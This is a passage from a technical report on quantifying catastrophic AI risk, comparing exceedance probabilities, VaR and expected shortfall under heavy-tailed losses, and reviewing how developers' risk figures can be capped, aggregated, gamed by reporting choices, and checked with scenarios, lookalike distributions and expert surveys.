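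The evidence for a tail index below 1 is much stronger for wars than for pandemics. The standard errors imply a 95% range of roughly 0.54 to 0.74 for wars and 0.4 to 1.7 for pandemics. Only about 25 pandemics are large enough to enter the fit. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) finds that a lognormal distribution, which has a finite mean without any cap, fits the pandemic data almost as closely as a power law. The two distributions differ mainly in the probability they assign to the most extreme events.

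The mean depends less on the exact population used as the bound than on how the method treats losses near it. Raising the bound for wars from 7.2 to 9 billion raises the corrected mean from 36.9 to 40.4 million. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, distinguish their smooth transformation from simply cutting off the distribution. With the published parameters for wars, the smooth transformation gives a mean of 30 million. Counting every loss above 7.2 billion as exactly 7.2 billion gives 34 million, and discarding those losses gives 21 million.

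A population bound makes the mean finite, but much of that mean still depends on an assumption about wars larger than any on record, and the bound adds no data on them. The deadliest war relative to population, China's Three Kingdoms war, killed about 19% of the people then alive, equivalent to just under 1.4 billion in 2015. On the fitted tail, about 40% of the mean comes from the part of the exceedance curve beyond that size.

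### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Even when losses have a physical limit, a risk measure may be infinite if it weights losses by how bad they are. Society can lose only a finite amount of consumption, because consumption cannot fall below zero. But *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows that the expected value of protecting future consumption can still be infinite, a result economists call the dismal theorem.

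Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and calls future consumption C. The argument needs three assumptions:

- An extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing. In the main model its value is C^(−η), where η is the strength of relative risk aversion.
- The logarithm of future consumption is μ + sZ, where Z is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, and s sets the spread of outcomes.
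- Nobody knows s. People estimate it from a finite number of observations, starting from a prior belief in which the probability density of large values falls only as a power of s.

Apart from a discount for time, the amount of consumption worth giving up today for one certain unit in the future is

E[C^(−η)] = E[exp(−η(μ + sZ))]

If people know s and the shock is normal, this equals exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. With η = 2, the part that depends on s is about 7 when s is 1, but about 5 × 10²¹ when s is 5 and 7 × 10⁸⁶ when s is 10. If s is unknown, we must average over all its possible values. Fifty observations make a large s very unlikely, and each further doubling of s divides its density by at least 10¹⁵. But going from 5 to 10 multiplies the part that depends on s by about 10⁶⁵, and later doublings multiply it by far more. The average is therefore infinite, and no finite amount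 of extra data changes that. The Aumann–Serrano index is infinite for Pareto losses for the same reason.

The same mathematics applies to a developer that models its losses as lognormal. If the developer estimates the spread from data, starting from a prior like Weitzman's, the mean loss and the expected shortfall are infinite, even though the mean would be finite for any known spread.

Weitzman gets a finite answer by introducing a parameter like the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against small risks of death. His parameter applies to the extinction of civilization or of the natural world as we know it. The answer depends heavily on this parameter, which is presumably very large and cannot be derived from the model.

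If losses are capped by assuming a minimum level of consumption, the result can depend heavily on the minimum chosen. With η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 10,000 to someone whose consumption has fallen to 1% of today's level, and 100 million to someone at 0.01%. A 1-in-1,000 chance of falling to the minimum therefore adds 10 to the expected value if the minimum is 1%, and 100,000 if it is 0.01%, although people lose at least 99% of their consumption in both cases.

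### Nordhaus's criticism and Weitzman's reply

Nordhaus (2009), *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepts that Weitzman makes an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argues that the theorem's conditions do not hold in many uncertain situations. A later draft, Nordhaus (2010), describes these as limited conditions on the structure of uncertainty and on risk aversion. Changing either kind of assumption can remove the infinity. If an extra unit of consumption has some maximum value, even to a person with nothing, its expected value cannot exceed that maximum. If the shock is normal, a firm upper limit on s also keeps the answer finite.

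Nordhaus also questions how Weitzman combined 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman used these studies, with an allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, to estimate that the chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming was about 5%. He called such estimates extremely crude.

Weitzman replies in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that the concern would remain even if the 5% were 2%. Nordhaus had objected that the utility function in the theorem can produce extreme results. Weitzman points out that Nordhaus uses the same function in his own climate models, so their results must also depend on it. Those models also take a formula for the damage from mild warming and apply it to catastrophic temperatures, where other formulas that fit mild warming equally well give very different estimates. Weitzman (2011) again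 treats the basic ideas as more important than their particular mathematical form.

Nordhaus seems right that the infinity depends on special assumptions, and nobody needs to accept that society should pay an unlimited amount to avoid a remote risk. But Weitzman is still right that replacing infinity with a finite number requires a bound on how bad the worst outcomes are, and past data help little in choosing it.

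### Disclosing a cap

A developer that publishes a figure based on capped losses should state four things:

- **The unit and period.** A bound on deaths in one year does not limit economic damage, and a bound on one year's output does not limit damage over a decade.
- **Who bears the loss.** A figure for the developer's loss should not appear as a figure for the public's.
- **The bound and how the calculation treats larger losses.** Discarding them can give a much lower mean than counting them at the bound.
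- **The reason for the bound.** World population rules out larger death tolls, whereas an insurance limit only passes the remaining loss to someone else. If the bound is merely the worst case that analysts consider plausible, the developer should say so and show how the figure changes with a bound ten times higher.

If losses can exceed the cap, the developer should also publish the probability that they will. Two developers might use the same $50 billion cap when one has a 1% chance of exceeding it and the other has a 0.001% chance.

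## Can separate catastrophic risks be added into one figure?

Adding separate VaR figures can understate the total risk even when every figure is correct. ES avoids this problem when losses have a finite mean, because the ES of the total never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures. When the mean is infinite, ES is infinite too, and the VaR of the total can exceed the sum of the separate VaRs at every confidence level. Exceedance probabilities still give an upper limit on the total risk if developers publish them for several loss sizes.

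### Two pathways with a VaR of zero

Suppose a developer's model could cause a catastrophe through biological misuse or a cyberattack, and each pathway independently has a 0.9% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss. Each pathway's 99% VaR is zero, because 0.9% is below the 1% limit. A regulator who added the two figures would get zero, but the chance that at least one catastrophe happens is 1 − 0.991², or 1.79%, so the 99% VaR of the total loss is $100 billion. Ten developers with one such pathway each would also each report zero, although the chance of at least one catastrophe among them is 8.6% a year.

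A developer could exploit this by splitting one risk into smaller categories. A single pathway with a 1.8% chance of a $100 billion loss has a 99% VaR of $100 billion. If the developer describes it as two pathways, each with a 0.9% chance of that loss, both VaRs are zero even though the danger is the same.

Subadditivity, one of the coherence axioms, rules this out by requiring that the figure for a total never exceed the sum of the separate figures. ES is subadditive, and the example shows why. In its own worst 1% of years, each pathway costs $90 billion on average. The worst 1% of years for the total consists of the 0.0081% in which both catastrophes happen and another 0.9919% in which one does. Each pathway causes a loss in about half of those years, contributing $50.4 billion to the average, so the ES of the total is $100.8 billion. Neither pathway could contribute more than $90 billion,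 because its average loss is no higher in any other 1% of years than in its own worst 1%. The ES of the total therefore cannot exceed $180 billion, however the two pathways are related.

Adding the pathways' VaRs can also overstate the VaR of the total. At the 99.5% level, each pathway has a VaR of $100 billion, and so does the total. Chen, Lin and Wang (2026) prove in *Universal Value-at-Risk superadditivity* that when losses have finite means, there is always some level at which adding VaRs overstates the total, unless the losses rise and fall together perfectly.

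### Sharing losses with an infinite mean

When losses have infinite means, there may be no such level. The simplest example is the Lévy distribution, the stable distribution with index 1/2, whose tail falls like a Pareto tail with α = 1/2. The average of two independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as twice one loss.

This is easiest to see with a random walk. The time a continuous random walk takes to first reach a line at distance 1 follows the Lévy distribution. To reach a line at distance 2, the walk must first reach distance 1 and then cover the same distance again, so the total time is the sum of two independent Lévy times. But the distance a random walk covers grows with the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. The sum of two Lévy times therefore has the same distribution as four times a single Lévy time, and their average has the same distribution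 as twice a single Lévy time.

Now suppose two companies each face an independent Lévy loss, measured in billions of dollars, and agree to pay half of each other's losses.

| Size of loss | Chance that a company pays more, without sharing | Chance that a company pays more, with sharing |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 24.8% | 34.5% |
| $100 billion | 8.0% | 11.2% |
| $1 trillion | 2.5% | 3.6% |

Sharing raises the probability that the loss exceeds any given size, so it is worse in the first-order sense. Averaging usually helps because it pulls a loss towards its mean. Here the mean is infinite, so *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean* (2025) argues that we should want a loss to stay as far from its mean as possible.

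A regulator who adds the companies' VaRs would badly underestimate the VaR of their combined loss. For two companies, the VaR of the combined loss is four times the VaR of one company's loss at every level, but adding the two VaRs gives a multiple of only two. For ten companies, the correct multiple is 100, but adding gives 10.

### The theorem for Pareto losses

Chen, Embrechts and Wang prove the same reversal for Pareto losses with α of 1 or less in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*. We can check the case of two equal shares with α = 1 and a minimum loss of $1 billion. The average exceeds x billion whenever either loss exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The chance of this is

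1 − (1 − 1/(2x − 1))²

which is greater than 1/x, the chance that a single loss exceeds x, for every x above 1. At x = 10 it is 10.2%, against 10% for a single loss. The full probability for the average is 11.5%, since two medium-sized losses can also bring it above $10 billion.

The theorem allows any weights, as long as at least two are positive, but it assumes that the losses all have the same "super-Pareto" distribution. A loss is super-Pareto if it has the same distribution as an increasing convex function of a Pareto loss with α = 1. The losses can be independent or weakly negatively associated, which means that learning that one loss is small never makes it more likely that the others are small.

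A second version of the theorem covers losses that occur only if a rare event triggers them, which is closer to AI catastrophes. The triggers can be the same event, different events or related events, provided they are independent of the loss sizes. The theorem compares the shared loss with a single loss whose probability is the weighted average of the trigger probabilities. *Further Developments on Stochastic Dominance for Convex Combinations of Infinite-Mean Random Variables* (2025) extends this version beyond Pareto losses.

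Sharing makes payments smaller but more frequent, and which effect is stronger depends on the tail index α. If α = 1/2, halving a loss makes it only 29% less likely to exceed a given large size, so two independent halves together are about 41% more likely to exceed it than one whole loss. If α = 2, halving a loss makes it 75% less likely to exceed that size, so two halves together are about half as likely to exceed it as one whole loss. In general, taking 1/n of each of n independent losses, instead of one whole loss, multiplies the probability of exceeding a very large size by about n^(1−α). For ten losses with α = 0.7, a plausible value for cyber losses, this factor is about 2. At α = 1 the factor is 1, so sharing hardly changes the chance of the very largest losses.

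The reversal cannot happen at every loss size when the mean is finite. Averaging identically distributed losses does not change the mean, which equals the area under the exceedance curve. So if the curve for the average is above the curve for a single loss at some sizes, it must be below it at others.

### Earlier and later results

Ibragimov (2009), in *Portfolio diversification and value at risk under thick-tailedness*, had already found that diversification, which usually reduces risk, increases it when tails are extremely heavy. For symmetric stable distributions, VaR at levels above 50% rises with diversification if α is below 1 and falls if α is above 1. These distributions allow gains as well as losses, so the result is not first-order dominance. But Ibragimov had proved first-order dominance in 2005 for stable losses that are always positive, including the Lévy example above.

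Later work relaxes the assumption that all the losses have the same distribution, since biological misuse and cyberattacks are unlikely to have the same tail. Chen and colleagues show that for independent Pareto losses with different tail indices, all 1 or less, the VaR of the total is above the sum of the separate VaRs at every level. Another extension shows that for independent Pareto losses with the same infinite-mean distribution, spreading a fixed total exposure more evenly makes the result worse. *Stochastic dominance for linear combinations of infinite-mean risks* (2025) gives a general condition for this that also covers Fréchet distributions, which describe the largest of many losses.

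An infinite mean is not always enough for the reversal, however. In the St. Petersburg lottery, a loss of 2^k has a probability of 1 in 2^k, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. A single loss exceeds 3.8 with a probability of 50%, but a combination of 10% of one loss and 90% of another exceeds it with a probability of only 41%. Liu and Mao (2026), in *Risk diversification for infinitely divisible distributions*, show that changing a distribution at moderate sizes can remove the reversal there, so the tail alone does not determine whether pooling is worse at every size. An estimate of α below 1 is therefore evidence that pooling is worse for very large losses, but not necessarily for smaller ones. Liu and Mao also construct a process with randomly arriving losses in which pooling is worse at every size over long periods, but not over a short one. A developer's choice of reporting period could therefore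 affect whether pooling is worse at every size.

Capping losses does not remove the reversal either, except near the cap. Suppose two Pareto losses with α = 1/2 are each capped at $100 trillion. If either reaches the cap, the average is at least $50 trillion, so the cap does not change the chance that the average exceeds any amount below $50 trillion. Ibragimov and Walden (2007), in *The limits of diversification when losses may be large*, find similar limits to diversification for bounded losses spread over a large enough range.

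### Why a different measure does not help

The problem in the first example came from VaR, since it did not arise when ES was applied to the same two pathways. For Pareto losses with infinite means, VaR correctly ranks sharing as worse, because the shared loss is more likely than the single loss to exceed any given size above the minimum. Any measure that respects first-order dominance must therefore give the shared loss at least as high a figure as the single loss.

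Coherent measures that depend only on the distribution are infinite for such losses, as the Lévy case shows. Positive homogeneity gives the average of two independent Lévy losses twice the figure of one, but subadditivity allows at most the same figure, so a positive figure must be infinite. Chen and colleagues prove a broader result for measures that, like VaR and ES, respect first-order dominance and are additive when losses rise and fall together perfectly. Under these measures, the figure for the total of perfectly dependent losses is the sum of their separate figures. If the losses are instead independent and Pareto with infinite means, their total is larger in the sense of first-order dominance, so its figure cannot be lower than that sum.

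This is a problem whenever developers share unlimited losses, for example through a mutual insurer with no policy limit. Chen and Wang describe a market model in which people who face super-Pareto losses may swap entire risks but never share them.

### An upper limit without knowing the dependence

Suppose three pathways have yearly chances of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6% of causing a loss above $100 billion. If their combined losses in a year exceed $300 billion, at least one pathway must have caused a loss above $100 billion. The chance of a combined loss above $300 billion is therefore at most 0.9%, whether or not the pathways are independent. In general, the chance that n losses add up to more than nx is at most the sum of their separate chances of exceeding x.

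To use this limit, a regulator needs exceedance probabilities for losses smaller than the total in question. Suppose two developers each have a 5% chance of a $60 billion loss and no chance of a larger one. Each could truthfully report no chance of a loss above $100 billion, but if the two losses always happened together, there would be a 5% chance of a $120 billion total. The list of pathways must also be complete, since the limit leaves out any catastrophe that nobody has thought of.

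A useful lower limit requires more assumptions. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (Vincent, 2025) considers independent losses for which halving a loss leaves it at least half as likely as before to exceed any given size, and likewise for other fractions. Pareto losses with infinite means meet this condition, even if they occur only after a rare trigger. The chance that the total of n such losses exceeds nx is then at least the average of their separate chances of exceeding x. For the three pathways above, the chance that the total exceeds 3x would be between 0.3% and 0.9%.

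### When pathways have a shared cause

Someone who steals a model could use it for both biological misuse and cyberattacks. Suppose theft has a 1% yearly chance, and each pathway then has an independent 80% chance of causing its $100 billion loss. Without theft, that chance is about 0.1% for each pathway. Each pathway still has a 0.9% chance overall, as in the first example, but the total is quite different.

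| | Never happen together | Independent | Shared theft risk | Always happen together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one catastrophe | 1.8% | 1.79% | 1.16% | 0.9% |
| Chance of losing $200 billion | 0 | 0.008% | 0.64% | 0.9% |
| Mean loss | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 99% VaR of the total | $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| 99% ES of the total | $100 billion | $100.8 billion | $164 billion | $180 billion |

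The shared theft risk makes a $200 billion loss about 80 times more likely than it would be if the catastrophes were independent. VaR is the same in both cases, but it falls to zero when the catastrophes always happen together. ES rises as they become more likely to coincide. The separate figures for the two pathways are the same in every column, so a regulator cannot tell which column applies unless the developer also publishes the chance of theft and the chance of each pathway after a theft.

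When losses have infinite means, stronger dependence between them can reduce the risk of their total. *Robust bounds in multivariate extremes* (2016) studies how large a portfolio's VaR can be when the dependence is uncertain. At very high confidence levels, the VaR of the total is approximately a fixed multiple of one loss's VaR, and the multiple depends on the dependence between the losses. The next table gives this multiple for ten losses with the same Pareto distribution.

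| Tail index α | Independent losses | Losses that are always equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 10 |

Ten independent losses give ten chances of an enormous loss, while ten equal losses give one chance of a total ten times as large. When α is below 1, the extra chances matter more, so equal losses are less likely than independent ones to produce a very large total. A theft that triggers several catastrophes does not reduce the likelihood in this way if their sizes remain independent, because a very large total usually comes from one enormous loss.

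Other forms of dependence do not necessarily restore the benefit of diversification. *Value at risk under dependence and heavy-tailedness*, by Ibragimov and Walden, studies losses with common shocks and assumes that people can spread their exposure over all of them. Diversification then lowers VaR when the means are finite but raises it when the tails are extremely heavy. *Fat tails and copulas* (2015) finds that diversification also raises VaR for tail indices below 1 under every kind of dependence in the classes it covers.

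Regulators who do not know how losses are related may assume, as a precaution, that they all rise and fall together, and so add the separate VaRs. For ten independent losses with α = 0.7, the sum would be only about 37% of the correct VaR at very high confidence levels.

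## Can an outsider estimate and check the reported figure?

Outsiders can check a reported figure well only when losses are frequent. A record without any catastrophe rules out little except a very high probability of catastrophe. Exceedance probabilities and VaR are generally easier to estimate and test than ES or R, but nobody can test any of the four on rare catastrophes soon enough to be useful.

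### What a clean record rules out

Suppose frontier developers have operated for a combined ten developer-years without causing a catastrophe. If the probability of a catastrophe in each developer-year is q and the years are independent, the chance of this record is (1 − q)^10, which is about 5% when q is 26% and lower when q is higher. The record is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual probability as high as 26% per developer.

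After n clean developer-years, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large. It takes about 598 clean developer-years to show that the probability is below 0.5%, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 1 in 10,000. Even showing that the 99% VaR is zero, which only requires the probability of any loss to be at most 1%, takes 299 clean developer-years.

A clean record never puts an upper limit on ES, because it contains no information about the size of catastrophes that have not happened. If the record is still consistent with a 0.5% annual probability of catastrophe, a loss of $1 trillion would give a 99% ES of $500 billion, and a larger loss would give a larger ES. A clean record puts no upper limit on R either, because R always exceeds the largest possible loss.

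Readers could combine the record with their own prior estimate, but ten clean years would hardly change an estimate held with confidence. A reader who initially considers every value of q equally likely will have an average estimate of 8.3% after ten clean years. A reader who starts at 0.1%, as confident as if they had already seen about 1,000 clean years, will end at 0.099%.

These calculations assume that the years are independent and q is constant. Ten developer-years might be five developers operating for two years each. If anyone able to misuse one developer's model could misuse all five, the record would contain only two independent observations, and the 95% limit would rise from 26% to 78%.

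A constant q is even less plausible because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. If the expected number of catastrophes doubles every year, the number for the coming year is about as large as the total for all earlier years. If no catastrophe has occurred, the 95% upper confidence bound on that total is about three, however long the record is. The expected number for the coming year could then also be about three, which means a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe. Better safeguards could also make the next model safer than an estimate based on the record would imply, but an outsider cannot tell from the record alone whether the risk is rising or falling.

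### Estimating a tail from smaller losses

Where smaller losses are common, actuaries can use them to estimate the tail. They choose a threshold u, keep the k losses above it and fit a Pareto tail to them. The standard estimate of the tail index is

α̂ = k / Σ log(Lᵢ / u)

where the sum covers those k losses. If many of them are far above the threshold, the sum is large and the estimated index is low, which indicates a heavy tail. The standard error is about α̂/√k. A lower threshold gives more data, but moderate losses may follow a different pattern from extreme ones.

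For example, an industry might have 1,000 firm-years of records, 50 of them with losses above $10 million, and an estimated α of 1.2. The standard error is 0.17, so the 95% range for α runs from 0.87 to 1.53.

| | α = 1.53 | α = 1.2 | α = 0.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of losing more than $1 billion | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 99.9% VaR | $129 million | $260 million | $897 million |
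| 99.9% ES | $372 million | $1.56 billion | infinite |

The exceedance probability varies by a factor of about 21 across this range and VaR by a factor of 7, but ES has no upper limit. The ratio of ES to VaR is 2.9 at α = 1.53, 6 at 1.2 and 21 at 1.05. It takes about 465 losses above the threshold to distinguish α = 1.1, where ES is finite, from α = 1, where it is infinite, and Cirillo and Taleb had only about 25 pandemics to work with.

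The table also assumes that the same Pareto tail continues beyond the largest recorded loss. This is a strong assumption for AI, because common losses and catastrophes may have different causes. Thousands of records of chatbot-assisted fraud would be of very little use in estimating the death toll of an engineered pandemic.

### Robustness

A risk measure is statistically robust if a small change in the data or the model changes the estimate only slightly. Kou and Peng cite Cont, Deguest and Scandolo (2010), who found that ES is less robust than VaR estimated from past losses. They also cite Linton and Xiao (2013), who found that inference for VaR in large samples works the same way however thick the tail is.

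Suppose the ten largest of 1,000 recorded losses average $20 million, and the largest is $50 million. If the largest turns out to have been $5 billion, the 99% ES rises from $20 million to $515 million, while the 99% VaR, the 11th largest loss, stays the same. A bank that wants a stable capital requirement may therefore prefer VaR, but in a report on catastrophes the corrected loss is probably the most important fact in the data.

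VaR is sometimes less robust than ES. If analysts raise their estimate of the annual chance of a $100 billion loss from 0.9% to 1.1%, the 99% VaR jumps from zero to $100 billion, while the 99% ES rises only from $90 billion to $100 billion. Catastrophe estimates are rarely precise enough to distinguish 0.9% from 1.1%.

Exceedance probabilities have neither problem. Moving 0.2 percentage points of probability from one loss size to another changes any exceedance probability by at most 0.2 points. R is the least robust of the four, since even a one-in-a-million chance of a new, larger loss raises R above the size of that loss.

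Kou and Peng use "robust" in a second sense, for a measure that allows for the model being wrong. They calculate the risk under several models and combine the results. A public report could print the results separately, as in the table above, so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the choice of model.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule for an elicitable quantity assigns a penalty based on the forecast and the actual loss, and the true figure has the lowest average penalty.

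For an exceedance probability, the penalty can be the squared difference between the forecast r and the outcome, which is 1 if the loss exceeds the stated size and 0 if it does not. If the true probability is q, the average penalty is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when r = q.

For the 99% VaR, the penalty can be 99 cents for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast and 1 cent for every dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar lowers the penalty by 99 cents if the loss is larger and raises it by 1 cent if it is not. These effects balance on average when the chance of a larger loss is 1%, which makes the forecast the 99% VaR. If the mean loss is infinite, so is the average penalty for every forecast, but measuring forecasts and losses on a logarithmic scale makes the average penalty finite for Pareto losses.

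Gneiting (2011) showed that no such rule exists for ES. A certain loss of 100 has a 99% ES of 100, and so does a 0.5% chance of losing 200. If such a rule existed, a forecast of 100 would have the lowest average penalty in both cases. It would also have the lowest average penalty if a coin toss decided between the two cases, because that penalty is the average of the other two. But the worst 1% of outcomes would then consist of a 0.25% chance of losing 200 and a 0.75% chance of losing 100, so the correct forecast would be 125.

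Those who prefer ES have several replies. One is to ask for VaR and ES together. Fissler and Ziegel proved that a scoring rule exists for the pair, as *Elicitability and backtesting* (2016) reports, and the result gives *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) its title. If ES is positive and finite, one suitable penalty for a VaR forecast v and an ES forecast e is

[v + (excess of L over v) / (1 − p)] / e + log e

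The average of the part in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, and its lowest value is the true ES. This follows from the inequality used to show that ES is consistent with second-order dominance. The average of the whole penalty is therefore lowest when v is the true VaR and e is the true ES. If the loss has an infinite mean, the average penalty is infinite for every pair of forecasts.

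Another reply is that backtesting, which checks whether one forecast fits the losses that followed, is a different task from comparing rival forecasts. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* (2016) notes that ES is "backtestable" in a sense Acerbi and Székely introduced, and cites a procedure for backtesting ES that Kerkhof and Melenberg published in 2004.

The paper's test checks VaR at several levels at once, which tests ES indirectly because ES is an average of VaRs. If the VaRs at 99%, 99.25%, 99.5% and 99.75% are correct, 1,000 days should produce about 2.5 losses between each level and the next, and about 2.5 above the highest. A bank that underestimates its tail will tend to have too many losses above the highest level. But the test only counts these losses, so one slightly above the 99.75% VaR has the same effect as one a thousand times larger.

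R is elicitable if the gamble has a positive mean and a largest possible loss. Let g be the gamble's outcome, with gains positive again. Suppose that raising the forecast W by a dollar adds log(1 + g/W) to the penalty, and that the penalty is infinite if the forecast is no larger than the actual loss. The average of this logarithm is negative when W is below R and positive when W is above it, so the average penalty is lowest at R. R does not exist for a catastrophic loss with no gains, so this method does not help there.

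| Measure | Effect of a small change in probabilities | Does a scoring rule exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exceedance probability | No larger than the probability moved | Yes |
| VaR | Usually small, but VaR can jump where the exceedance curve is flat | Yes |
| ES | No upper limit if losses are unbounded | Only together with VaR, and only with a finite mean |
| R | Can jump above any newly possible loss | Yes, for gambles with a positive mean and a largest loss |

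Scoring rules give developers very little incentive to report honestly when catastrophes are rare. If the true annual probability is 1 in 1,000 and a developer reports zero, its average penalty under the squared-error rule is only 0.000001 higher than if it had reported the true probability. In the 999 years out of 1,000 without a catastrophe, the developer scores better than an honest competitor.

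### Moving losses past the quantile

An outsider may not notice when a developer lowers its VaR by making a catastrophe rarer but much larger. For example, if the developer moves several separately stored models into one better-protected system, break-ins become less likely, but a successful one exposes every model.

| | Separate systems | One central system |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk | 1.5% chance of losing $10 billion | 0.8% chance of losing $200 billion |
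| 99% VaR | $10 billion | 0 |
| 99% ES | $10 billion | $160 billion |
| Chance of losing more than $100 billion | 0 | 0.8% |
| Chance of ten years without a catastrophe | 86% | 92% |

The change moves the whole loss past the 99% quantile, so VaR falls to zero even though the mean loss rises from $150 million to $1.6 billion. It also makes a record with no catastrophes more likely, so an outsider who counted catastrophes would probably see nothing wrong.

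The developer could also get a VaR of zero without changing its systems. If its analysts believe the annual chance of a catastrophe is between 0.5% and 2%, they can choose 0.9% as their estimate. If the true chance were 1.1%, an outsider would need roughly 10,000 developer-years of data to show that the estimate was too low. The same choice would lower the 99% ES by only 10%, so the developer would gain much less from it.

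### Scenarios and underwriters

Without records of AI catastrophes, researchers have turned to invented scenarios, comparable technologies, models of misuse and expert opinion.

Carpenter and colleagues ask underwriters to price invented scenarios by estimating how often each would happen and how much it would cost. In one scenario, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a laboratory at a school, company or government agency, and leaves traces in twenty New York subway cars, which 5,000 people then ride. If underwriters expected this once in 2,000 years at a cost of $40 billion, it would add $20 million to the expected annual loss. The frequency and cost used here are only illustrative, since the paper gives no estimates of AI losses.

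The method yields an expected loss and a variance. It assumes a finite mean loss, and its variance formulas also require a finite variance, so they don't apply to Pareto losses with α of 2 or less. A regulator could use the same inputs to estimate VaR and ES by adding up the frequencies of all scenarios that cost more than a given amount. For rare events, this sum is close to the probability of exceeding that amount, and repeating the calculation for different amounts gives a curve from which VaR and ES can be calculated.

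The uncertainty of such estimates is hard to judge. Carpenter and colleagues treat the underwriters' mistakes as random errors that average out to zero, which increase the variance but do not bias the expected loss. But underwriters who read the same scenarios may well make the same mistakes, and there are no real catastrophes to correct them against. Keeping the underwriters separate from the scenario writers should still help, since a sceptical underwriter can assign a very low frequency to a frightening story.

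Relying on past events alone would be worse. The paper estimates the frequency of events as the number observed divided by the years of observation, and the variance of that estimate as the frequency divided by the years. If no events have been observed, both are zero, even though ten years without an event are compatible with an annual probability of 26%.

### Lookalike distributions

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) borrows loss distributions from comparable technologies. An analyst might start with data on conventional warehouse robots and assume that an AI system behaves the same way 98% of the time. In the other 2% of cases, the loss comes from a heavy-tailed distribution that represents failures specific to AI. As data on the AI system accumulate, the analyst updates both parts of the model.

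Perrier applies the method to an invented delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them. Two computer simulations estimate the exceedance probability, VaR and ES of the total cost or delay. One links the stages through correlations, and the other has each stage move between normal operation, minor failure and major failure.

| | No AI | AI in some stages | AI in every stage |
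|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated stages: 95% VaR | 42.84 | 37.78 | 30.58 |
| Correlated stages: 95% ES | 50.45 | 44.82 | 63.09 |
| Failure states: 95% VaR | 91.44 | 127.64 | 166.60 |
| Failure states: 95% ES | 129.83 | 165.64 | 210.77 |

In the first simulation, using AI in every stage lowers VaR by 29% but raises ES by 25%, because the AI failures are rare and severe. A business that reported only VaR would report a lower risk. In the second simulation, both measures rise by more than 60%, so even whether VaR rises or falls depends on how the analyst links the stages.

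The results have no error ranges, and the inputs are mostly assumptions. For forecasting, the heavy-tailed part is supposed to represent extreme errors, but these average only 3.74, while ordinary errors are typically about 8. The warehouse stage uses a Pareto distribution for its rare failures, and if its tail index were 1 or less, the simulation would produce a finite ES even though the true ES is infinite.

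### Models of misuse

Risk models for AI misuse, such as the one in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the resulting harm. If analysts give each factor a range of values, a simulation can produce a distribution of losses, from which they can calculate an exceedance curve, VaR and, if the mean is finite, ES.

Breaking the problem into steps lets outsiders challenge each assumption separately, but it does not make the result precise. Suppose the 90% range for each of the three factors covers a factor of ten, such as 1 to 10 attempts a year. The 90% range for expected harm then covers a factor of about 54 if the errors are independent and roughly lognormal, and a factor of 1,000 if all three estimates are too high or too low together. Even a careful model could therefore give a range of $100 million to $5 billion a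 year for the expected loss.

### Asking 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts see each other's anonymous answers and can revise their own. It ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts. For each of 24 risks, experts in that area divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic harm, covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss or a global collapse of democracy.

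| Risk | Chance of catastrophe in five years (95% interval) | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Centralization of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |

The survey yields one exceedance probability for each risk, at a threshold that mixes money, lives and damage to institutions. It does not yield VaR or ES, because the top level has no upper limit. If 21.5% were the chance of losing more than $100 billion, the chance of losing more than $1 trillion would be 5.4% under a Pareto tail with α = 0.6 and 0.7% under one with α = 1.5. The financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where the level below catastrophic stops, and $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the catastrophic threshold from $10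 billion to $100 billion after pilot testing because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

The intervals in the table understate the uncertainty. They show how much the panel's average might change with a different sample of similar experts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and a larger panel would have narrower intervals even if all its members shared the same bias. Saeri and colleagues report that individual experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic harm. They describe the figures as summaries of expert belief and warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

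Forecasters with a record of accurate predictions might give lower figures. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they concern much larger catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths, so the figures are hard to compare. Saeri and colleagues consider their results consistent with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude. For 21.5%, that margin would include about 2%.

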